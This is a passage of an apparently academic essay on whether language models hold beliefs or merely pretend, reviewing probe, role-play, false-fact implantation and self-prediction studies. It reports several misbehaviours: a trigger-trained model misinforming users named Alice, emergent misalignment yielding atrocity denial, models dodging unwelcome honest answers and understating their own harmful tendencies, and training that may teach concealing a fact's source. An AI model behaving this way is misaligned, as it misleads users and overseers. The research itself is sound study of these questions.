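A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, so a model could be in between believing and not believing, as Schwitzgebel says Juliet is. The criteria also don't fully separate belief from pretense. A network might mark statements according to what most people would say, which would be fairly accurate and coherent and very useful for predicting text. These marks would differ from marks of truth only where most people are mistaken. Or the network might mark what is true for the character it is playing. If the marks for the same statement change whenever the character does, they look more like the contents of Nichols and Stich's separate store for pretense than like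 beliefs. Researchers have begun to use truth probes to test whether the marks change in this way.

### What carries over from human minds

Leslie's child has to see the banana as a banana while she pretends that it is a telephone. The counterpart in a network would be a record of the facts that stays the same while the character speaks falsely, and that helps shape what the character says. The dishonest car dealer would be pretending in this sense if the network still represented the true prices and they affected which lies he told. Researchers can look for such a record, but it is less clear that a network has any counterpart of the child's wish to play. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise the possibility that a model in a fictional scenario is following what it takes to be an instruction, which would give it a motive of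 sorts. Others, such as Summerfield and colleagues, deny that there is any underlying agent to do the pretending.

The concept of alief applies in part to language models. Gendler's visitor to the glass walkway has a representation, a feeling and a readiness to move, and training can link a representation to a readiness to produce certain words. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, concluded in its preliminary reasoning that this was correct, but began its answer by calling the sum incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. The model's behaviour resembles Gendler rummaging for the wallet she had just said was in New Haven, although it could also be a plain malfunction.

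A language model has no muscles to tense, so it lacks the bodily part of alief unless a raised probability of some output counts. Whether it has the feeling is an open question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes produces panicky text when playing Pokémon, and its decisions tend to get worse at the same time. Fear has similar effects in people, but the model could behave this way without feeling anything like fear.

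In Gendler's theory, self-deception also requires a pretense that seems vividly true to the person. A network can assign a high probability to a statement, and its activations may represent the statement as true. Neither implies that the statement seems true to the network in the way that Alan's brilliance seems true to Alan, because such vividness is a feature of conscious experience. Those who think experience is essential to belief will therefore say that even fully meeting the four criteria is not enough.

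### Words learned from believers

People who say "I believe it will rain" usually do believe it, so the sentence is evidence of a belief. A language model learned the sentence from such people and can use it appropriately whether or not it has any state like theirs. The model is nearly as likely to produce the sentence without a belief as with one, so the sentence barely changes the odds that it has one.

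Some of the avowals language models make are plainly borrowed from human writing. Berger and Dung quote a model's statement that the thought of public speaking made its heart race and its palms sweat. Marks and colleagues report another case, in which a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the phrase "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind such wording, as people see faces in clouds.

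It can help to ask whether a person would say the same thing to themselves, but this doesn't work well for models. Marks and colleagues started a passage of private reasoning for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Stories about dangerous AI often involve paperclips, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that training had given the model this goal. Developers can also directly train a chatbot to say particular things, such as that it has no emotions.

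It is unclear whether a language model can be sincere. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that people answer questions for reasons, and asks whether models do. The argument from words starts from a sincere statement, meaning one made with the intention of telling the truth. Someone who isn't sure that a chatbot has intentions can't assume that its statements are sincere.

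The argument works better for plain facts than for feelings or goals. A network asked whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia could follow something like Evans's procedure and answer from whatever it has stored about Canberra, without inspecting itself. Its answer would then be decent evidence that it has the information, but not that it holds the information as a belief.

### Actions that follow the prompt

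A model's behavior can change completely with its prompt, which makes the argument from actions hard to apply. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers who want an example of deception often describe a fictional situation that encourages it, and the model may take this as a cue to write fiction. In one of their cases, the prompt made the model a secret service agent with a reason to deceive the president, and its reply addressed the user as "Mr. President". The model acted as if it were deceiving someone, but the user wasn't the president and may not have been someone it was trying to fool. Clearly asking the model to stop playing and answer honestly would help to distinguish deception from fiction.

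A prompt can also change what a model believes. Suppose the hotel's instructions include a made-up laboratory report that finds a painkiller in the well. The chatbot's recommendation might then be honest, given that evidence. Removing the prompt removes the evidence along with the role, whereas Nora would still remember in February a report she had read in May. A different answer without the prompt therefore wouldn't show that the chatbot had been pretending.

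Other behaviour may be a trained reflex. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. The model acts as if it wanted Alice to be misinformed, but it may have no view of what she believes, just as a dog can learn to whine at the door without any view of what its owner thinks. Its behaviour would be harder to dismiss as a reflex if its wrong answers varied with what Alice already knew.

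When Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that models do little except output probabilities for words, there was little behaviour to observe. Models now search through code and run simulated businesses, which gives researchers much more to study. Berger and Dung suggest varying the incentives and the cues about character separately. If a model acts on its own beliefs and desires, its behaviour should depend more on what it stands to achieve. If it is playing a part, its behaviour should depend more on how the text describes the part. A defender of role-play can reply that the model may be playing someone who responds to incentives. Researchers can at least return a model to exactly the same state and change one sentence at a time, which nobody could do with Nora.

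## Experiments on what language models say and what they represent internally

A language model playing Charles Darwin may tell a user that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all space. Without the role, it will say that no such substance exists. We can't tell from its words alone whether playing Darwin changed what the model represents as true or only what it wrote. Researchers have tried to find out by reading the model's activations, usually with a truth probe.

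### How a truth probe works

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained their probes roughly like this:

1. They took 800 true and 800 false statements about plain facts.
2. They ran each statement through the network and recorded the activations at its last word, in one of the network's many layers.
3. They gave each activation a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum came out high for true statements and low for false ones.
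4. They checked that a probe trained on some sets of statements also worked on a set it had not seen.
5. They rescaled the sums so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

The raw score is *s* = *w* · *x* + *b*, where *x* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant. The rescaled score is (*s* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*), where *F* and *T* are the average raw scores of the false and true statements. If *F* is −2 and *T* is 3, a new statement with a raw score of −1 has a rescaled score of 0.2, so the network represents it much more like the false statements than the true ones.

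A probe that separates the true statements from the false ones might be detecting something other than truth. True statements also tend to be more plausible, and similar sentences probably appeared more often in the network's training text, so the probe might be detecting that familiarity. It might also be detecting coherence, meaning how well a statement fits the surrounding text. A remark about the aether fits a conversation with Darwin, so a higher score there need not mean that the network has changed its assessment of physics.

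### Fifteen historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues tried to address this by comparing two sets of falsehoods. They chose 15 personas: ten real people, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, they collected 120 false claims that it would have accepted and 120 on similar topics that it would have rejected, such as invented events or errors that people had already corrected. Before any role-play, the probe gave both sets nearly the same score.

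They then got the models to adopt the personas in four ways. The first was a prompt describing the character. The second was a list of up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life that never named them. The third was fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. The fourth, a deeper form of character training, began with a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The researchers trained the model to prefer answers that followed this description over its own out-of-character answers, and then trained it on self-descriptions written in character.

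For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. Like training on insecure code, this can make a model express harmful views on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The falsehoods in this comparison were different, and included denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible.

To test behaviour, the researchers wrote a false claim into the conversation as if the model had already made it. They then either asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" or asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, were as follows:

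| Training | Movement of probe score towards "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that produced broad misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the model spoke as the persona in 98 per cent of its answers to questions such as who it was and when it lived. Yet the falsehoods that the persona would have believed scored 0.43 on the probe's scale, compared with 0.86 for claims that were both true and accepted at the time. The model also gave up most of these falsehoods when challenged. Backing down could be part of the act, since the instructions for Darwin describe him as modest and ready to admit uncertainty. But modesty explains little of the difference between false and true claims, because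 the same fine-tuned models defended 65 per cent of the true ones. The model seems to keep track of the facts while it plays the part, much as Leslie's child still knows what a banana is while pretending it is a telephone.

Even so, role-play had a small effect on the readings. When a prompt set up the character, scores fell for all kinds of statements, including true ones, but they fell least for falsehoods the character would have held. The network may have partly accepted those claims, or the probe may have been responding to how well they fitted the character. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a separate probe could distinguish falsehoods the character would have held from those it would have rejected with 95 per cent accuracy, using a pattern of activations almost unrelated to the one for truth. This is consistent with the network keeping what a character would say apart from what is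 true, as Nichols and Stich think a pretending child does. But this probe may only have learned to recognise outdated science.

The figure of 0.12 for deeper character training is less secure than the other two. Elsewhere in the paper, it is the gap between held and rejected falsehoods, not the movement of the held ones, and it comes from a layer where the original model's probe did no better than chance on statements in chat format. In a later layer, where the probe worked, the gap was 0.20, while ordinary fine-tuning produced almost none. Because training can also change how a network encodes truth, the researchers had retrained the probe for each model. The gap was 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original probe's weights and a new scale. It was positive each time, so character training probably did change something, but the gap's exact size is unreliable. The misalignment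 result is more secure, because the original probe showed an even larger movement.

Behaviour and probe scores disagree in several places. The character-trained model defended its claims slightly more often than the misaligned one, although its probe score had moved less than half as far. The misaligned models also defended false claims about ordinary facts, where the probe score on Llama had hardly moved. They seem to have become more likely to defend any claim they have made, and if a model defends everything it has said, its defence of a claim is weak evidence that it represents that claim as true. The two measures agreed better among the models fine-tuned on in-character answers, where a model defended about 7 per cent of statements with probe scores well below average and 27 per cent of those with scores well above it.

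### Facts that researchers implant

Role-play does not show whether a model could come to hold a falsehood the way it holds facts it learned in training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give models 24 false beliefs. Some were plausible, such as one about which tour a golfer decided to join, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers stated the false claim in a persuasive prompt, edited the weights that seemed to store the true version, or fine-tuned the model on tens of thousands of invented articles and textbook passages that took the claim for granted.

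Editing the weights worked badly. With the other two methods, the models used most of the false facts without being asked about them. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, for example, used the higher figure when writing code for a smart oven. Slocum and colleagues also told the models that they had just been trained on something false, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted models often gave it up, while the models trained on documents usually kept it, unless it was absurd. Like Juliet, the model that had learned the inverse cube law had only some of the dispositions that go with the belief. It used the law to solve physics problems but could pick it out as an error when asked to criticise a text.

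Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to challenge as a sign of deep belief, but a model could believe something without resisting challenges to it. Being told that its training contained a falsehood gives a model good reason to reconsider. A prompted model that then drops the fact may have believed it because of the prompt and properly changed its mind. A model that sticks to 450°F through four rounds of good arguments looks more like Helton's woman with the brain injury. Resistance is still useful to measure because it shows how firmly a fact is fixed in the model.

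The probe results give some support to this reading of the prompted models. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the facts supplied by a prompt as true, and the original facts as false. Sturgeon and colleagues found much less change when a prompt set up a persona. The studies differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the smaller change is that Slocum's prompts gave the model grounds for thinking that the fact was true, whereas a prompt to play Darwin only assigns it a role.

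Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. It detected most of the falsehoods, missing only some of the most plausible ones that models had learned from documents. The researchers point out that a detectable difference isn't necessarily disbelief. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

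Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one small model to accept whatever fact appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They read its activations with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates them into the words they make likelier, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but hardly ever in the trained model. The trained model still gave up the fact under pressure more often than models trained on documents about a single fact. In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. They warn that this may have taught it to hide where the fact came from without strengthening its belief in the fact.

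### The four criteria put to the test

Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for a belief-like representation were accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four with probes on a range of models. Large models did well on accuracy, and coherence was moderate. With probes trained on varied data, the direction for truth was consistent across topics, as uniformity requires. Adjusting activations along the direction a probe had identified changed the models' behavior reliably, which the researchers count as use. They conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal form of functionalism.

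The result for use is not decisive. Herrmann and Levinstein require the network to use the representation as it would use a belief, by combining it with other information to work out what to write. Changing the activations shows that they affect the output, but a representation that merely made the model more agreeable would affect it too. It would be better evidence if changing whether the network marks "the shop is open" as true also changed the route it plans for someone's errands.

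Moderate coherence is also hard to interpret without knowing how much coherence a belief needs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found little exact coherence, and argues that a model can approximate it without meeting the formal standard. People don't meet that standard either. But there is no sign that anything in the network works to remove a contradiction once it is exposed.

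### Beliefs taught through reactions

All these studies concern facts about the world, about which a model usually already has plenty of information. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs about oneself in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They drew on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to, explains and copes with events. They fine-tuned ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The reactions expressed one of six core beliefs (incapable, worthless or unlovable, or their opposites) but rarely named it.

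The researchers then gave the models a multiple-choice questionnaire with one answer for each belief. Some questions were of kinds the training had not covered, such as why something had gone wrong or what a person would notice in a room. On these, the models chose the answer that matched their training 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, when they chose it about one time in six. Training on neutral replies did not have this effect, and a general shift towards gloomy or cheerful answers could not explain all of it.

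The training also changed how models answered factual questions. On questions that both groups could answer correctly, models trained on "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on "capable" ones. The two groups did equally well when that option wasn't available, so "I don't know" was poor evidence of what these models had stored.

It is less clear whether the models had come to believe that they were incapable. Their judgements about other people changed by similar amounts, even about someone who never appeared in the training, whereas a person who thinks herself incapable usually thinks that other people manage better. When the researchers subtracted how likely each answer was after a neutral opening, the shift in one model fell to about 6 points and was no longer larger for the trained belief than for the others. This suggests that the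 training had mostly made certain sentences more likely whatever the situation. Describing the character in a prompt also reproduced most of the behavioural effects, so those effects don't show whether a model has a belief or is playing a role. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses, and they didn't test whether contrary evidence would change it.

About 340 reactions had a large effect here, while 300 in-character answers hardly moved the probe in the role-play study. The two studies used different measures, but they also dealt with different topics. A model has learned from a vast amount of text that there is no aether. Wu's models had no settled view before training about whether they were capable, so the training had little to overcome. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that false facts were easiest to implant when they conflicted least with what the model already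 knew.

### Claims to have experiences

When a model claims to be conscious, there is no known answer to check the claim against. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) asked instead whether such claims are a kind of role-play. They told seven models to keep focusing on their own focus, then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Each model claimed some experience in between 66 and 100 per cent of its answers. Six of the models did so at most 2 per cent of the time when they had first written about Roman history, had first discussed consciousness in general, or were asked the question with no introduction.

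For the seventh model, Claude 4 Opus, the automatic judge may have counted uncertainty as a claim of experience. It recorded such a claim every time the model received the question with no introduction. But in the excerpts that the paper gives as typical of those answers, the model says that it can't identify a clear experience or can't verify one.

The next experiment avoided this problem by asking a yes-or-no question. Researchers can break a network's activations down into thousands of *features*, patterns that they label by the kind of text each appears in. Berg and colleagues picked features in Llama 3.3 70B with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". They gave the model the focusing prompt, turned several of these features down or up together, and asked whether it was conscious. It said yes in 48 of 50 trials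 with the features turned down and in 8 of 50 with them turned up, a difference far too large to be chance.

If the claims were role-play, turning up the role-play features should have produced more of them. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it *denies* having experiences, as developers train many chatbots to do. They also found that the model was more accurate on a test of common misconceptions with the features turned down (0.44) than with them turned up (0.20), and they take this as a sign that the features govern honesty in general.

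This is weaker support than it looks. Someone who repeats a common misconception is usually mistaken, not lying, so the test measures accuracy more directly than honesty. The test also compares two altered versions of the model, so it doesn't show whether turning the features down made the model more accurate than usual or turning them up made it less accurate.

Another explanation is that turning the features down weakened the trained habit of denying consciousness. Berg and colleagues reply that the adjustments produced no claims of experience without the focusing prompt, and didn't make the model noticeably more likely to write violent or sexual text. This counts against the idea that the adjustments weakened the effects of the model's training in general. But the model might claim experience only when a prompt invites it to and its habit of denial is weaker, which would also fit the results.

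As further evidence, the researchers note that different companies' models described the state in similar words. But models will use similar words if they take them from the same prompt. The prompt contained "focus", "present state", "self-referential" and "disciplined", and one model's five adjectives for its state were focused, present, recursive, self-referential and disciplined.

Berg and colleagues raise the hardest objection themselves. A model that learned to describe experiences from conscious people's writing could claim to be conscious without having those experiences and without representing its claim as pretense. Features linked to deception or role-play would then not need to be active, and turning them down might even make the model imitate a sincere writer more faithfully.

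If the labels on the features are roughly right, the experiment suggests that the model wasn't producing its claims the way it produces lies and performances, and that there is no special reason to trust its denials. But a sincere claim can still be false. A drug that stopped people from lying wouldn't stop a woman with the Capgras delusion from saying that her husband is an impostor.

A truth probe can't settle the matter either. Researchers can calibrate one on statements about capital cities because they know which are true, but nobody has a similar list for statements about what language models experience. Even if a probe gave "I am conscious" the same score as "Paris is in France", that could be a result of the training text too.

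## Experiments on what language models say and what they do

Suppose a language model reads a patient's medical details and estimates a 30 per cent probability of kidney disease. In a new conversation, it reads the same details and decides whether the patient should have a test. If both answers come from the same belief, an observer should be able to predict the decision from the estimate. Checking this requires only the model's answers, whereas a truth probe looks for the belief in the model's activations.

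Three studies from September and October 2026 compared what models say or represent with what they do. One found close agreement and another found almost none. The third found a gap that shrank when the model reasoned before acting.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) worked out what should follow if the probability a model reports is the belief behind its decision. They ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so the model can't match one to the other. The model should become more likely to order a test as its reported probability of disease rises. Learning the decision also shouldn't help an observer who already knows the reported probability guess whether the patient has the disease. If it does help, the model used information in its decision that was missing from its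 report. In diagnostic tasks from four areas of medicine, models' decisions did contain some extra information, though only a little in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, went further and tried to predict many answers from a single hidden number. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the cases were patients who might have kidney disease. In the second, they came from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, they described social science experiments, and the model had to predict which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

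The models answered 16 questions about each case, three requiring a probability in some form and 13 requiring a decision. Many of the decisions were equivalent. In one, the model had to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. In another, it could take a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. In a third, missing the disease counted as four times as bad as an unnecessary test. Someone who cares only about the average outcome should say yes to all three if she thinks the probability is above 20 per cent, and no if she thinks it is lower.

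Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number *z* and treat it as the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1. For each yes-or-no decision, they use this formula:

log-odds of saying yes = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 when *p* is 0.5. For a given question, *a* and *b* are the same for every patient, and only *z* varies. As an invented example, suppose that *a* is 2.77 and *b* is 2 for the question about the bet. The chance of accepting is then 16 per cent when *z* is 0.1, 50 per cent when it is 0.2 and 75 per cent when it is 0.3. A larger *b* would make this change more abrupt. The most capable models came close to having a fixed threshold.

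The researchers estimated *a* and *b* from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or inferred it from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. For capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If the model screened one patient and not another, for example, the formula had usually given the first a higher chance of screening. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. In the best models, the answer to one plain question asking for a probability predicted the rest almost as well as all the other answers together.

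Weaker models were less predictable and more affected by the wording of a question. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to order a test, even when the two choices were equivalent. They were still more likely to accept the bet when *z* was higher. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model has a degree of belief but doesn't turn it into choices consistently. A person who dislikes gambling might show the same pattern.

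These results make it reasonable to attribute beliefs to capable models if, as interpretationists hold, a belief is whatever best predicts behaviour. But they don't distinguish belief from pretense. If a prompt told a model to play a doctor who thinks kidney disease is very rare, the model would probably give low estimates and order few tests. The formula would fit those answers well, but *z* would describe the doctor rather than the model.

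It is also unclear how long the beliefs last. The researchers told the model to reason before answering every question, so it may have worked out a new estimate each time. When they had two models reason several times about the same case, about half the variation in the probabilities the models gave depended on which line of reasoning they had followed. The network may have a general tendency to judge a patient one way, but part of the estimate depends on the reasoning in a particular conversation.

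### Moving into a wall

In the kidney study, a model's decision was an answer about an imaginary choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a model that had to act repeatedly and deal with the results. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. Before each move, it saw the whole grid as text. The researchers analysed 3,194 moves from 200 attempts.

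In three of the failures the researchers examined closely, the model tried to move into a wall. When they asked it about the same grid, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. This looks like Gendler's search for her wallet, but it may be more like the case of Ben, who would remember the closed bridge if his wife mentioned it. The researchers asked their questions in a separate run, and the questions may have brought out information that the model hadn't used when it chose the move.

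To measure such failures more generally, Okcu and colleagues used probes to decode from the activations how likely the model considered each possible situation, including where it was on the grid. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation it could move into. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the best available move, given the decoded belief, minus the expected value of the move the model made.

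Suppose the decoded belief gives a probability of 0.8 that the model is next to an opening and 0.2 that it is next to a wall. Moving up is worth 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its expected value is 1.6. Moving left is worth 1 in either case. If up is the best move given the belief, the gap is 0.6 when the model goes left and zero when it goes up, even if there turns out to be a wall.

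The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model choose immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned, so its moves seemed to fit its beliefs better after reasoning. But both estimates behind these figures are weak. In situations the probes hadn't seen in training, they identified the model's exact location 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards, compared with 2.6 per cent for guessing. Before reasoning, nearly all the wrong answers were one cell away, but afterwards the probe was off by more than one cell in about 39 per cent of cases.

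The model had access to the grid throughout, so it probably had not lost track of its location. The probe used activations from the last few words of the model's reasoning, which may have carried more information about the move than about the location. On 15 grids, asking the model whether a neighbouring cell was blocked always produced the correct answer, while the probes were right 73 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the direction.

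The estimated values have a similar problem. The researchers inferred one set from the model's immediate moves and another from its moves after reasoning. The first set predicted 29.2 per cent of the immediate moves and the second predicted 45.2 per cent of the later ones, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. Values that predict the moves better tend to rate the chosen moves more highly, which makes the gap smaller. Some of the gap's fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may therefore reflect a better estimate of the values rather than a closer connection between belief and action.

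Other measurements from the study are easier to interpret. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and checked which move it favoured. It typically settled on a move about halfway through, after changing its preference six times on average. For 682 of these changes, they also checked its answers to six questions about the grid, such as whether there was a wall to the left. At least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct, so the model was choosing badly even though it still had the facts they asked about.

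Changing the text of the reasoning had a much larger effect. The researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second-favourite move was correct. If the model had so far given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it switched to the second-favourite every time. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6 per cent of the time. The model adopted a conclusion it hadn't reached, as people do when they defend a survey answer that an experimenter has secretly reversed. A model that has to reason in steps normally does well to rely on what it has already written, so this isn't necessarily a defect.

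### Predicting its own conduct

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models about their conduct in general. One test measures how often a model gives up a correct exam answer when the user objects. The rate varies with the subject of the exam, so the researchers asked the model to predict its rate for each subject and compared the predictions with what it did. Their nine sets of tests also covered lying under pressure, biased decisions and cheating on tasks. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning.

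The correlations below measure how well each kind of prediction identified the situations in which a model most often showed a given behaviour. A perfect prediction would score 1, and one unrelated to the behaviour would score 0.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, given an outline of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its account of capable AI systems in general, given the same outline | 0.16 |
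| Its prediction about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about capable AI agents in general, given the same items | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the same items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The figure of 0.04 is low partly because Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject. A prediction that is the same for every subject can't rank them, so it counts as a correlation of zero. The figure of 0.35 slightly overstates how well the other models predict, because averaging several predictions cancels out some of their errors. A fairer comparison tests one model's predictions against both its own behaviour and that of other models. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, so hardly anything in the predictions was specific to the model that made them.

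When asked about itself, a model predicted harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often than when asked about AI systems in general, but it predicted higher scores on tests of ability. Training may have taught it to say that it would never behave harmfully. Blandfort and Pawar also can't fully rule out that it has a better idea of its behaviour than it reports.

Giving the models records of their past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19, but another model that read the same records reached 0.28. Unlike the models, the people choosing between rental homes knew more about their own choices than observers did.

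Special training may help models predict their own behaviour, but the evidence is mixed, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes. Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models with the same information. In a similar comparison in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models each learned from records of their own behaviour and the other's, and neither predicted itself better than the other model did.

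*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to choose between options by giving their features randomly chosen weights. The models' reports of these weights correlated about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices, while models without the training could not guess them. But the trained models may have been recalling a fact about the weights stored during training rather than observing how they made a decision. Blandfort and Pawar found a further problem when they trained models on their own records. The training changed how the models behaved, so their improved predictions partly described their earlier behavior.

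### Judging a patient and judging oneself

The agreement that Smolin and Wilder found is compatible with the poor predictions that Blandfort and Pawar found. A model doesn't need information about itself to estimate a patient's risk. It uses the patient's age and blood pressure, much as Evans used facts about armies and treaties. If it uses them in much the same way every time, its estimates and decisions will agree.

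Suppose someone now asks the model how often it would drop a correct diagnosis if a senior doctor disagreed. To answer, the model would have to predict the results of many conversations that haven't taken place, rather than look in a patient's file. It has read a great deal about how AI assistants behave but may have little information about its own record. So it could consistently judge that a patient has kidney disease, give up that judgment when a doctor objected, and deny, sincerely or not, that it ever gives in to pressure. Kaipeng is in a similar position when he predicts in the barracks that he will be calm in battle.

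The grid study also gave the model a case to judge, but the model was fairly small, and the researchers could only roughly estimate the beliefs and values they compared with its moves. Errors in those estimates could make the model seem to act against its beliefs even if it always acted on them. Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models were more consistent, so a more capable model might also move around the grid more sensibly. We have less reason to expect it to describe itself more accurately. On the four sets of tests where Blandfort and Pawar could compare models of different sizes, the largest models' self-descriptions were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller ones.

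### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. Researchers have reported similar gaps in language models, but the size depends heavily on how they question the models. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models choose between pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, to produce a ranking of 16 values. They then gave the models 3,000 written dilemmas in which such values conflicted and worked out a second ranking from the models' choices.

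When the models had to pick a side every time, the agreement between the two rankings varied widely among models. When the researchers let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the first part, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. A model with no settled preference between two values will give a more or less arbitrary answer when forced to choose, and the new options removed many of those answers. Paying people to admit that they didn't know a political fact had a similar effect in surveys of partisans.

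When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below. Many models declined so often that few choices remained to rank. The same model's choices could therefore appear consistent or inconsistent with its stated rankings, depending on which answers the researchers allowed. Reminding models of those rankings before the dilemmas didn't reliably improve consistency, and Claude models became less consistent.

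In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that choices in written dilemmas are hypothetical and have no consequences for the model, so they had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In some trials, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

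In other trials, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The researchers estimate that the models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Given Blandfort and Pawar's results, asking a model whether it avoids these questions would be a poor way to find out.

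Making a model do the task is an improvement, though nobody knows whether a longer task is any burden to the model. These choices are also weak evidence of what it believes. A model that avoids telling someone whether his novel is any good may have judged the novel bad, or it may have made no judgment and learned in training that such conversations go badly.

### Association tests for models

Association tests for humans measure reaction times. Language models have no comparable reaction times, so researchers look at which words a model pairs together or the probability it assigns to each pairing (*Implicit Bias in LLMs*, 2025). *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes work by Bai and colleagues, who found that models that pass direct tests of prejudice still pair social groups with words in biased ways. This looks like alief, since the associations conflict with what the models say when asked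 directly.

A simpler explanation is that the models know how people write. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that much simpler programs, which represent a word by the words that tend to appear near it, also show associations like those found in tests of people. A person who knows a stereotype can complete it without accepting it. When someone asked ChatGPT how its pairings might be wrong, it immediately identified the bias.

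If the associations guide what models do, they should predict it. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested this with altruism. Twenty-four models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" under "self-interest" or "other-interest", rated their own altruism, and chose between helping themselves and helping others in 17 short scenarios. The sorting scores had no clear relation to the choices. The correlation was 0.22, which could easily be chance. This is unsurprising, because even a selfish person who knows what "generous" means will put it under "other-interest".

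Andric also reports that the models claimed to be 77.5 per cent altruistic but acted altruistically only 65.6 per cent of the time. The comparison is inexact because the first figure is an average rating of 5.65 on a seven-point scale, converted into a percentage. No model predicted that it would choose altruistically 77.5 per cent of the time. In one scenario, the option counted as selfish was to wait for help instead of swimming out to a drowning stranger, although waiting may be good advice.

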